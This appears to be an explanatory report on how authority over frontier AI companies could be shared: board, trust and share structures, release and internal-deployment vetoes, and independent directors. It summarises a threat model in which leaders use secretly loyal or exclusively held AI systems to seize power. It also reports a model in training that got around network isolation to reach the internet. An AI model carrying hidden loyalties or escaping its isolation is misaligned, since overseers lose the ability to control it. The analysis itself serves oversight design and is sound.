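# Designs for sharing decision authority over frontier AI companies

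## Who decides at a frontier AI company today

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train AI systems at or near the highest level of capability. Their leaders decide what to train, which employees may use a new system before anyone outside the company has seen it, when to release it and with what safeguards. A few executives and founders hold most of that authority. Analysts and legislators have proposed several ways of spreading it: independent directors, directors elected by staff, government representatives on the board, ethics boards whose decisions bind management, and rules requiring several separate approvals for a major deployment. Each proposal would change part of a company's ordinary structure, which this section describes first.

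### From shareholders to the chief executive

Shareholders own a company and elect its directors, who meet as a board. The board hires the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them. It also approves the largest transactions. The chief executive runs the business day to day, including releasing products, unless some document says otherwise. Since shareholders seldom vote on business decisions and directors seldom make them in detail, most of the power each group has is in choosing and replacing the people one level down.

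In the simplest company, each share carries one vote. Under a dual-class structure, one class of shares, usually the founders', carries more. Suppose a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one. A founder who owns a fraction f of all the shares casts 10f votes against the others' 1 − f, and wins every ballot if f is more than one eleventh, or a little over 9%. Anyone with enough votes to decide shareholder elections is a controlling shareholder, however small the stake. *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026) describes the structure as common among founder-led technology companies, and adds that even there the board typically keeps the formal authority to remove the chief executive. The founder is protected indirectly, because directors who used that authority could lose their seats.

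Formal authority is the power a company's governing documents grant, while actual authority is the power its holder can use without being overridden, denied information or replaced. The two can diverge quickly, as they did in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned four days later.

Stock exchanges try to narrow the gap by asking for independent directors, who have no employment, business or close personal ties to the managers or the controlling shareholder. But Nasdaq relaxes some of its rules for a "controlled company", where a single holder or group controls the election of directors. Anthropic and SpaceX, xAI's parent, qualify for this exemption. Anthropic uses it to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

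Anthropic and OpenAI have both adopted the legal form of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose in its charter. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the company warns investors it may delay or abandon opportunities in pursuit of that purpose. The form legally allows directors to put safety ahead of profit in a given case, but it doesn't add anyone to the decision, and the directors still choose how much weight to give each consideration.

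### The danger the proposals address

One reason to share authority is to guard against ordinary bad judgment, such as a rushed launch. A more serious worry is that a leader could misuse AI systems that surpass human experts. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use such systems to seize control of a state. It lists the heads of AI projects among those most likely to attempt this, along with heads of state and military officials.

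Their argument starts from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse. AI systems that could do those jobs would remove the need for their consent, and a leader might get them built to obey one person. In one of the study's scenarios, a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical constraints as well, but management answers that these would hurt productivity. The system then complies with unethical but lawful requests, including some that later help a coup.

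A second route is hidden loyalty. A chief executive could direct an AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. That generation would design its successors the same way, until secretly loyal systems were running in the armed forces. The third route is exclusive access. Executives could keep the newest system to themselves, on grounds of security or productivity, and use it for political strategy, propaganda, weapons design or breaking into military systems, while everyone else had only weaker systems.

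The study's argument rests on mechanisms and illustrative scenarios, with some support from experiments in which researchers built "sleeper agent" models that hide a goal until they can act on it. All three routes require capabilities well beyond those of April 2025, when the study appeared. The two that involve loyalty also require governments or armies to adopt the systems, so they are less of a concern if armies are unlikely to give AI control of their weapons. This objection has less force against exclusive access, which doesn't require anyone outside the company to adopt anything.

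Forethought accepts that a leader bent on seizing power could remove many of the safeguards first. But it argues that one person cannot unilaterally remove government oversight or technically enforced terms of service, and that safeguards may prevent an opportunity to seize power from arising before a leader has thought seriously about taking it. It adds that leaders who do not know who will end up with the most power have reason to want the protections too.

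The study's summary makes ten recommendations. Six are for developers:

- write rules that forbid AI systems from assisting coups;
- improve the systems' adherence to those rules, with tests by several independent groups;
- audit models for secret loyalties;
- build information security that holds even against senior executives;
- share information about capabilities, intended model behaviour and the use of computing power;
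- share the capabilities themselves with multiple independent stakeholders.

The other four recommendations are that governments require all this through procurement and law, build the technical capacity to oversee AI projects, set rules for their own use of AI, and avoid one centralised project unless other risks make it necessary. The recommended rules would require military systems to come from several suppliers and bar any one person from directing enough of them to stage a coup.

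The ten recommendations would thus spread authority within a project, across several projects and towards the state. None of them mentions a board of directors. Security that holds against senior executives requires someone those executives cannot dismiss, but the summary does not specify who that is, who appoints them or what they may veto. Proposals for sharing authority over a company have to specify these details.

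### Who holds the authority now

The table shows formal authority as of late November 2026.

| Company | Who appoints directors | Who can remove the chief executive | Who can stop a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | A trust appoints four of seven; the founders' 50.1% vote decides the other three | The board; the trust only by changing the board | Unclear from the prospectus; reportedly the chief executive and one other officer |
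| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all of them | The company's board | The chief executive; the foundation's safety committee can also halt it |
| Google DeepMind | Its parent, Alphabet, whose founders received extra votes | Alphabet | Management, by default |
| Meta | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg casts about 61% of the votes | The board, whose members he can replace | Management, by default |
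| xAI (SpaceX) | Shareholders; Elon Musk controls the outcome | Holders of Class B shares, in effect Musk, under an April 2026 draft | Management, by default |

"Management, by default" is based on the general rule that executives run the business, not on a document in which Google, Meta or SpaceX names the person who decides.

Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement. It went public on 19 November 2026 with five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Public investors buy Class A shares, which have one vote each. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, together these shares carry 49.9% of the vote on general shareholder matters. The remaining 50.1% belongs to a single Class F share, held by a company of seven co-founders. A majority of the seven directs that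 share, so any four of them can settle a vote (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

Class F stock gives founders more durable control than ten-vote shares do. A founder with ten-vote shares loses voting power when the company issues new stock or the founder sells shares. The Class F percentage stays fixed however many Class A shares Anthropic issues, and Class F stock carries no economic rights, so the founders' control does not depend on how much of the company they own. That control has no set end date and lapses only after most of the founders have gone.

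The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company, acts as a counterweight. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. It cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. To remove him, it would have to install directors willing to do so and wait for them to vote. Its four directors would be enough if the board decides by ordinary majority. However, the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees other than the founders can hold a separate class of stock that votes on limited matters. If that reading is right, the trust's majority is secure only while the founders and employees disagree, or while neither group objects to what the trust is doing.

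None of this establishes who decides on a release. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate in the prospectus for leaving such questions to the board. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document on catastrophic risk, may specify who does. According to Conservative Free Press' *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom*, version 3.0 gives final approval to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, while the board and the trust receive the risk reports. This is a minor outlet's paraphrase and is worth checking against the policy itself.

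When OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions before agreeing not to oppose the change. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) leaves the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the new corporation. The foundation owns only 26% of the equity, but it alone can appoint and remove the corporation's directors (Mondaq, *CA and DE AGs secure safety and oversight commitments*). Directors of a public benefit corporation usually balance its mission against shareholders' financial interests, but in safety and security decisions OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission. The advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026) ranks this as the most important of the twenty concessions that the two states obtained.

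The memorandum also specifies, where Anthropic's prospectus is vague, that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett says the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee. Normally, though, the committee need not act for a model to be released. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether it is safe enough to release.

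The committee's independence is more limited than its powers, because many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. In 2025, the Delaware Department of Justice gave OpenAI one year to have at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, who do not sit on the company's board (*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). OpenAI now has two, the minimum Delaware asked for. The chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board as a nonvoting observer.

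At the other three companies, control rests mainly on the founders' votes. Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes at Meta, according to Mint's *Meta suspends plan to issue new shares to Mark Zuckerberg*. Selling ordinary voting stock to pay for AI would reduce that share, so in October 2026 Meta announced a class of non-voting shares. These would let the company raise money, and let Zuckerberg sell up to half his stake, without weakening his control. Investors sued, alleging that the board had given in to undue pressure from him. He would keep his existing votes even if they won. Meta has agreed not to issue the new shares during the case, and the trial is due to start on 19 April 2027, according to CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit*.

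SpaceX, which now owns xAI, goes further. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, gives Class B shares ten votes each and lets their holders elect a majority of the board. Musk held around 94% of that class and roughly 85% of all votes before the listing, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. An April draft of the prospectus also said that only a vote of Class B holders could remove him as chief executive or chairman. Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard Law School told Wang and Binnie that such a clause is uncommon, because controlling shareholders usually rely on their power to replace the board. Governance experts cautioned that the clause's full effect would depend on the company's founding documents. If those documents match the draft, SpaceX's directors lack the formal authority to remove their chief executive, which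 Meta's directors have.

Google DeepMind is the hardest to classify because it is part of Alphabet and has no public shareholders of its own. Mint notes that Google gave its founders supervoting shares before it went public. A proposal to share authority over DeepMind is therefore effectively a proposal about Alphabet.

### Four questions to put to any design

OpenAI's committee has an explicit right to halt a release, but two of the dangers that Forethought describes, hidden loyalties and exclusive access, can develop before release, during internal deployment, when a company uses a system it has built. A design that covers only public launches would leave out much of what its supporters fear.

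Any account of who appoints and removes the trust's members has to include whoever wrote the rules. Anthropic's founders took part in choosing the first trustees. The founders' own share of control was added late. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared seven successive drafts of the prospectus and found that the first left control with the trust and gave the founders no such share. The trust kept its four seats, but the founders gained substantial power alongside it before any stock was sold to the public.

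A committee that first hears of a problem from the managers it supervises will usually hear their version of it. Outsiders see even less. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when companies have to disclose so little. Anthropic's listing made its share terms public, whereas OpenAI submitted its draft prospectus confidentially in June 2026, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026).

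If Anthropic's founders deadlock, the Class F share is voted in proportion to all other shares, so the other shareholders decide. With seven members, the founders' group can tie only if someone abstains or leaves. What happens without a decision matters even more for a model release. OpenAI's committee holds a blocking right, which lets it stop an action but not start one, so a release goes ahead if the committee is split, slow or badly informed. If the memorandum had required the committee's consent instead, the same split would prevent the release.

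## Choosing which decisions to share

The first step in designing a power-sharing arrangement is to name the decisions it will cover. A frontier AI company makes too many decisions for an outside body to review them all, but eight kinds matter most in determining who controls its technology. The ratings below are rough judgements because no measurements exist.

| Decision | How often it arises | Can the company undo it? | Value to someone seizing control |
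| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting a large training run | A few times a year | Mostly: it can pause or scrap the run | Moderate |
| Internal deployment | A few times a year for new models, constantly for changes | Partly: it can withdraw access, but not the work already done | High |
| Public release | Several times a year | Usually, unless outsiders can download the model | Low |
| Access to model weights | Daily for research staff | No, once someone has copied them | Very high |
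| Changing the rules a model is trained to follow | Occasionally | Partly: later models may inherit the change | Very high |
| Government and military contracts | Occasionally | Slowly | High |
| Removing the chief executive | Rarely | Yes | High for whoever can prevent it |
| Changing the governance rules | Rarely | Often not, if the new rules protect themselves | Very high |

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the company's safeguards. Forethought considers senior executives the most serious threat here, because they may already have the necessary permissions or be able to demand them. It suggests requiring several people to approve the use of versions without guardrails. But technical staff fine-tune models all the time, and any fine-tuning could produce a model that ignores its original rules, so a committee couldn't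 approve each case. It could approve the standing rules on who gets access and decide on exceptions.

Changing a model's rules can be as simple as editing its model spec, the document that describes how it should behave. Control over this document has little effect unless someone also checks that the company trained the model to follow it. Forethought notes that inserting a secret loyalty into a model might not be illegal.

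Authority over contracts is easier to share because contracts already have two parties. Forethought calls them a particularly promising route, since a company and a government could each hold a veto over especially dangerous projects. Its study also recommends strong independent boards and continued influence for employees even after AI systems could replace them.

### Consulting, blocking and initiating

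A right to be consulted lets its holder hear about a decision and comment on it, after which management may decide as it likes. A blocking right lets its holder refuse consent. A right to initiate lets its holder start an action, such as an audit, a shutdown or the dismissal of the chief executive.

Much of what companies accepted in autumn 2026 belongs to the weakest category. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September, calls for each company to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes a committee that oversees the auditors' reports and ensures that the company addresses problems, but lists no power to refuse a deployment. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes giving independent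 evaluators the kind of access employees have. They would assess the company continuously, report publicly at least quarterly and have a clear route for escalating concerns. This would give them a strong right to see and report, but not a veto.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. Such terms matter even to a body with a veto, because it needs to know what it is being asked to approve.

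A veto has a different weakness. It only works on proposals. Suppose a committee must approve new systems before they go into internal use, and it approves one in March. In May a member learns that two executives are using the system to look for weaknesses in government networks. There is no new proposal for the committee to reject, and with only a veto, it can't order the system shut down.

One remedy is to let the committee order a halt. Another is to make its permission expire, so that continuing requires fresh consent. OpenAI has built something similar into its research computers. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), each research job has an identifier, and a central service called Control Room checks whether the job is still authorised whenever the job needs output from a model. Once Control Room records a job as terminated, the output stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room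 fails, every request is refused. But the 35 seconds run from an instruction to stop, and a governance document still has to specify who outside management may give that instruction.

### When one person can act or refuse alone

Giving more people the power to act can make decisions worse, even if all of them mean well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine N people who can each take the same step alone. The step has a true value V to the common good. Each person estimates V with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is positive.

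If V is negative, the chance that a given person wrongly sees it as positive is

p = 1 − F(−V),

where F(x) is the probability that the error is no greater than x. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake, and so takes the step, is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

When any one member of a group can take a step alone, the most optimistic person decides for everyone, and the larger the group, the further its highest estimate is likely to be above the truth. This is called the unilateralist's curse. If a step's true value is −1 and each person's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, one person acting alone would wrongly take the step about 16% of the time. The chance that someone takes it rises to about 50% with four people and 58% with five.

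The same arithmetic applies in reverse to vetoes. If the step is worth +1 and any of five people can block it, the most pessimistic person decides, and there is a 58% chance that at least one person will see the step as harmful and block it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. They propose a majority vote as one remedy for both problems. With the numbers above, a vote among five people would reach the wrong decision only about 3% of the time.

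These figures probably overstate both problems inside a single company. Colleagues who read the same test results tend to make the same mistakes, and if their errors were identical, five people would do no better or worse than one. The model also assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good. A chief executive trying to seize power is not, so a veto against him may be worth having even if it sometimes blocks a useful product. A veto holder can act in bad faith too, and the paper presumes that some Security Council vetoes reflect national interests.

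The paper also raises a historical objection to its own argument. Much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals who defied their contemporaries. The paper discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. It concedes that history does not clearly support its view, a concession that *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites. In response to the objection, the paper suggests that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority.

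Another reply, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, argues that whether agents suffer from the curse depends on how they reason. People who know that others could also act can demand better evidence before acting themselves. In one version of the 2016 model, the best policy for each person is to act only if they estimate the step's value at above 0.54 when two people could act, or above 1 when four could. This would be hard for rival executives, who would need to know roughly how many others could act and expect those others to be equally careful.

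It helps designers to separate steps that are hard to undo from steps that are easy to undo. Several executives should not each be able to copy the weights out of the building, because it would take only one mistaken optimist for the weights to get out. But several people could each have the right to order a short pause, because a mistaken pause only causes a delay. Ellsberg's case is a reason to let individual employees report concerns without first winning a vote.

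### Why release comes too late

A company's own staff may use a system for months before its public launch. This is a drawback of requiring approval at launch, which is otherwise an attractive point because it has a date and everyone can see it. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, was available inside the company from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement on 7 April. Anthropic then gave it to a small set of cybersecurity partners and said it did not plan a general release, so a rule that applied only to general release would not have covered it.

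The internal version of a model may also be the more dangerous one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how companies do research with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. Internal systems may be able to read private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Some employees can change a system's instructions, which ordinary customers cannot.

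Companies may have growing reasons to keep their best systems to themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that they could use these systems to automate their own researchers' work and gain an advantage by denying competitors a useful tool. The report acknowledges that evidence for a trend is thin because companies disclose so little. It treats the undetected accumulation of power as one of two main threats from internal deployment. Requiring approval only for release could make this threat worse, because a committee that blocks a launch for good safety reasons leaves insiders with exclusive access to the system.

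Lawmakers have only partly dealt with the internal use of frontier models. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) that safeguards must also address risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors". California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two state laws on frontier AI, require large developers to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines the word. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has a wider gap because its ban on non-compliant deployment takes effect only when a system leaves the developer's custody.

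A better trigger is hard to draft because a model can move gradually from experiments to everyday work, so internal use may have no clear beginning. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools every day in February. By March the system may be far more capable, although the company could call each change too small to report.

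Delaney and colleagues offer a test that a designer could borrow. A system falls within its scope if it poses a higher risk than anything the developer has already released, which happens if it:

- is more capable;
- has fewer safety features;
- or was trained in a novel way that makes hidden bad behaviour harder to rule out.

Adding one tool or fixing a bug does not count. The company has 14 days to send regulators a full update if changes seriously undermine its earlier argument that the system is safe. A quarterly report is meant to catch small changes that add up.

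This test is for reporting and would need adapting before it could govern consent. A delay of fourteen days may be tolerable for a report, but a body with a veto has to decide before the system goes into use. The company also applies the test to itself. Comparing each system with the last one the body approved could limit that discretion, because a month of small changes would then count as one large change. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as internally deployed if it does privileged work, such as research or generating training data, even if customers can also use it. It proposes that companies disclose who has access, which uses are prohibited and how long the model works without human direction. A body deciding whether to consent would want the same information.

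OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, but the company says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the internal Safety Advisory Group. That wording does not require the committee's consent for internal use.

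Even a decision about internal deployment can come too late for some dangers. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, an OpenAI model still in training got around the company's network isolation on 20 September and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from later that month, treats continuing a training run as a separate decision. It says that structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

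### A rule of thumb

The first decisions to share should be those that would let managers escape the arrangement. Only outsiders whom the managers cannot replace should be able to change the governance rules, remove the chief executive or exempt senior executives from access controls. Managers can still propose these changes.

Any other decision should be shared if the company could not undo a mistake, or if the decision would give a few insiders a capability that others lack. These decisions include the largest training runs, the first internal use of a system that meets Delaney and colleagues' test, the standing rules on access to weights, changes to a model's rules, and military contracts. They also include releasing downloadable weights, or any system markedly more dangerous than those already available.

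Managers can make the remaining decisions alone, including routine fine-tuning within approved limits, product updates and the release of systems no riskier than those already on sale. If a shared decision comes up every day, the approvers should set a rule for decisions of that kind and review only the exceptions, because people who must approve something daily will soon stop reading what they approve.

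## Independent directors facing a dominant founder

Most listed companies already have directors who do not work for the chief executive. Giving these directors more authority is the simplest way to share decision-making, because it requires no new body. But a controlling shareholder can usually replace them. The main rules on American boards, set by the stock exchanges and Delaware law, take little account of this power in defining independence.

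### What the rules test

The exchanges judge a director's independence mainly by ties to the company or its managers. At a company without a controlling shareholder, independent directors must form a majority of the board. They also handle matters in which managers have a personal interest, including executive pay and the choice of auditors. The requirements are weaker at controlled companies, where one person, such as a founder, or a group holds more than half the votes for directors. These companies need only an independent audit committee. In *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders*, Bebchuk and Hamdani (2017) count 220 companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American companies, where a single shareholder held more than half the votes at the end of 2016.

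Delaware's corporate statute does not require independent directors, but the state's courts encourage companies to appoint them by offering easier treatment in lawsuits. Judges normally apply the business judgment rule, letting a decision stand if the directors were informed and considered the matter. If a controlling shareholder stands to gain personally, for instance from his own pay, the judge may instead apply a test called entire fairness, under which the defendants must show that both the process and the price were fair. Approval by independent directors can sometimes restore the business judgment rule, an effect lawyers call cleansing.

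Delaware judges also look for ties to the controller when deciding who is independent for this purpose. They have declined to treat as independent a director who owned a plane jointly with the controller, and another who had been the controller's close friend for over 50 years and worked for a company the controller influenced. Yet in a 2004 case about Martha Stewart's company, the state's Supreme Court held that her 94% of the votes was not enough to create reasonable doubt about a director's independence. A director may therefore count as independent even if their seat depends entirely on the founder.

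### The founder's power over the seat

Bebchuk and Hamdani, both law professors, argue that directors have a reason to please a controlling shareholder, who decides whether they join the board and whether they stay on it. They have little reason to protect the other shareholders, who can neither elect nor remove them. Directors may also feel grateful to the person who chose them, which is consistent with studies of boards that chief executives helped to select. The controller doesn't have to threaten anyone, and if he drops a troublesome director, his lawyers will make sure he gives some other reason.

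The hope of future jobs adds to the pressure. *Beyond Beholden* (Lin, 2019) challenges the usual focus on a director's past ties to the controller, documenting that controllers often give nominally independent directors senior posts or board seats at other companies they control. A founder who runs several companies has more of these positions to offer.

Bebchuk and Hamdani accept that directors care about professionalism and integrity as well as keeping their seats. They cite studies from Korea, Taiwan, India and China suggesting that ordinary independent directors can raise share values even at controlled companies. But they argue that corporate law doesn't rely on good character alone anywhere else.

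A more direct objection is that directors have reputations to protect. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, once compared independent directors in a freezeout, where a controller buys out all the other shareholders, to small chimpanzees facing an 800-pound gorilla that wants the rest of the bananas. But he and two co-authors have argued that in other conflicts, directors may resist the controller to protect their reputations. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2025), in *How to Control Controller Conflicts*, reply that investors watch a freezeout more closely than most other conflicts, so reputation should matter less outside freezeouts. A director who hopes for re-election also has to worry more about the controller's opinion than about anyone else's. The reply seems right for a company whose founder has a secure majority, but it has less force where the founder needs outside investors' votes.

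### Directors whom other shareholders can keep

Bebchuk and Hamdani would give the other shareholders a say over a few board seats, held by "enhanced-independence" directors. Shareholders decide on a director's first appointment, re-election and removal. The other shareholders could have no say, a veto or the sole decision on each of these, which gives 27 possible arrangements.

A double vote gives shareholders unconnected with the controller a veto over the election of independent directors. A candidate needs a majority of all votes and a majority of the votes cast by those shareholders. At Meta, Zuckerberg's 61% of the votes would decide the first vote, but if everyone voted, a candidate would also need more than half of the remaining 39%.

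The paper argues that vetoes may not be enough, because the controller knows more about the candidates and scattered investors seldom pay to propose their own. It proposes an arrangement that even people worried about weakening controllers should accept. The founder and the other shareholders must both agree to a director's first appointment. After that, the other shareholders alone decide on re-election, and nobody can remove the director early without their consent. The founder can therefore keep out someone he considers unfit, but he can't punish a director later for voting against him. These directors would vet only decisions on which the controller's interests conflict with other shareholders', and they would hold a minority of seats, so the founder could still set strategy.

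Several places have tried versions of this. The table is based on their classification in 2017 and shows whose consent decides each question.

| System | First appointment | Re-election | Early removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual American rule | Controller | Controller | Controller |
| American Stock Exchange rule for dual-class companies, 1976 to mid-1980s | Other shareholders, for a quarter of the board | Other shareholders | Other shareholders |
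| Italy | Other shareholders, for at least one seat | A new vote between lists | Controller |
| United Kingdom, 2014 rules | Both, on the first vote | Both, on the first vote | Controller |
| Israel | Both | Other shareholders can decide alone | Both |

The British rule could only delay a controller with more than half the votes. If the two groups disagreed, the company could hold another vote between 90 and 120 days later, and an ordinary majority would decide it.

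In Italy, shareholders propose competing lists of candidates, and the most popular minority list gets at least one seat. The law caps the stake needed to submit a list at 2.5% of the shares, but a 2013 study that Bebchuk and Hamdani cite found minority lists in only 40% of elections. Israel requires at least two "external directors", who serve three-year terms and can be re-elected twice. Hamdani and Yishay Yafeh found that institutional investors there did not vote on directors even when the law let them veto the controller's candidates. The American Stock Exchange's rule has lasted better than its legal force would suggest, since 26 dual-class companies, including The New York Times, still followed it in 2012.

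This evidence shows that companies can operate with such directors and that investors often neglect their rights, but not how often the directors stopped a controller from doing something harmful. The Asian studies don't show this either, because they measured share value and mostly concerned ordinary independent directors. Bebchuk and Hamdani helped to design Israel's reforms, which gives them useful experience but also a stake in the idea.

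Directors who answer to outside investors could make an AI company less cautious. Those investors have good reason to resist overpaying a founder, but much less reason to delay a profitable launch, and they may want it sooner than he does. For a designer concerned with AI safety, the part of the remedy worth borrowing is that someone other than the founder decides whether a director stays. The foundation has that power at OpenAI, and the trust has it for four of the seven seats at Anthropic, though it is unclear whether founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

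### What outsiders can find out

Even a director with a secure seat may make bad decisions for lack of information. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) studied American companies that had to add outside directors under the rules that followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies normally choose their own boards, so if firms with more outsiders do better, it is hard to tell whether the outsiders helped or whether successful firms attracted them. The legal requirement made this easier to tell. Performance improved when outsiders joined firms that were easy to learn about, and got worse when they joined firms that were hard to learn about. The study estimated this difficulty from the work of stock analysts, including how many followed a company and how far their forecasts disagreed.

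By that measure, outside directors might find it easy to get information about Alphabet and Meta, since many analysts follow their earnings. But a director deciding whether to allow a new model needs to know what it can do, who has already used it inside the company and how well the safety tests would catch a model that was hiding something. Analysts can't supply this information, and managers usually control access to it. For safety decisions, then, a frontier AI company seems hard for outside directors to learn about, though the study measured companies' performance and its result may not carry over to safety.

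To rely less on managers, independent directors could hire their own technical staff and receive reports from outside evaluators, of the kind GovAI proposes, before managers edit the findings. In *How to Enhance Directors' Independence at Controlled Companies*, Strampelli recommends giving directors backed by minority shareholders full access to information about the controller's dealings with the company. He also recommends that companies disclose more of these directors' views, so that a director who gives in too easily risks their reputation. Fully disclosing a board disagreement about a model's hacking abilities could be dangerous, but the company could publish the vote and a short reason.

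### Tesla's pay plan for Elon Musk

In 2018 Tesla's board and shareholders approved a pay plan for Musk worth up to around $56 billion (O'Connell, 2025). A shareholder sued, and in January 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery ordered Tesla to cancel the plan (*Richard J. Tornetta v. Elon Musk et al*, 2024).

Musk owned 21.9% of Tesla, far less than the exchanges' threshold for a controlled company, but the court found that he controlled Tesla for the purposes of this decision. It cited his shares, his standing as a founder and "Superstar CEO", Tesla's dependence on him, and his close ties to the directors who negotiated on the company's behalf. Half the board was not independent of him, and he dominated the process that led to approval. The court therefore applied the entire fairness standard, and Musk and the directors could not show that the plan met it.

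The directors had money at stake too. Petty, Albano and McKissick (2024), in *It's Not DE, It's You*, note that the ruling closely followed a $735 million settlement under which Tesla directors returned pay. Shareholders had accused them of unjust enrichment. A well-paid director has more reason to avoid displeasing anyone with influence over board seats.

Tesla then asked its shareholders to approve the plan again, and holders of a majority of the shares not tied to Musk did so. The court still refused to change its ruling. According to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk's Tesla Compensation*, it reasoned that the vote could not remove the risks that a conflicted controller poses to other shareholders, and that the company's explanatory document was materially misleading. Stites & Harbison's *Second Time's No Charm* includes retaliation against the company among those risks.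 Shareholders may vote for a plan they consider excessive if they fear the founder will retaliate when it is rejected.

On 19 December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court (2025) reinstated Musk's pay plan and awarded the plaintiff nominal damages of one dollar. It held that cancelling the plan was the wrong remedy, partly because nobody could put Musk and the company back where they had been in 2018. The justices said they had "varying views on the liability determination" and did not settle whether the plan was fair. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025) describes ruling on the remedy alone as the narrowest of three ways to decide the appeal.

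The lower court's findings about the board therefore stand without the Supreme Court's endorsement, and Musk kept the award. The Supreme Court also cut the fee for the plaintiff's lawyers, which will probably discourage such cases. A court that reviews a board's decision years later may no longer be able to undo it.

### Delaware's change of test

In March 2025, before the Delaware Supreme Court ruled on Musk's pay, the state's legislature changed the law with a statute known as SB 21. Since a 2014 case known as *MFW*, a freezeout had qualified for the gentler rule only if both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders approved it. Judges gradually applied this double requirement to other deals that benefited a controller, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2024 that it could apply beyond freezeouts. Under SB 21, approval by independent directors is enough for deals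 other than freezeouts.

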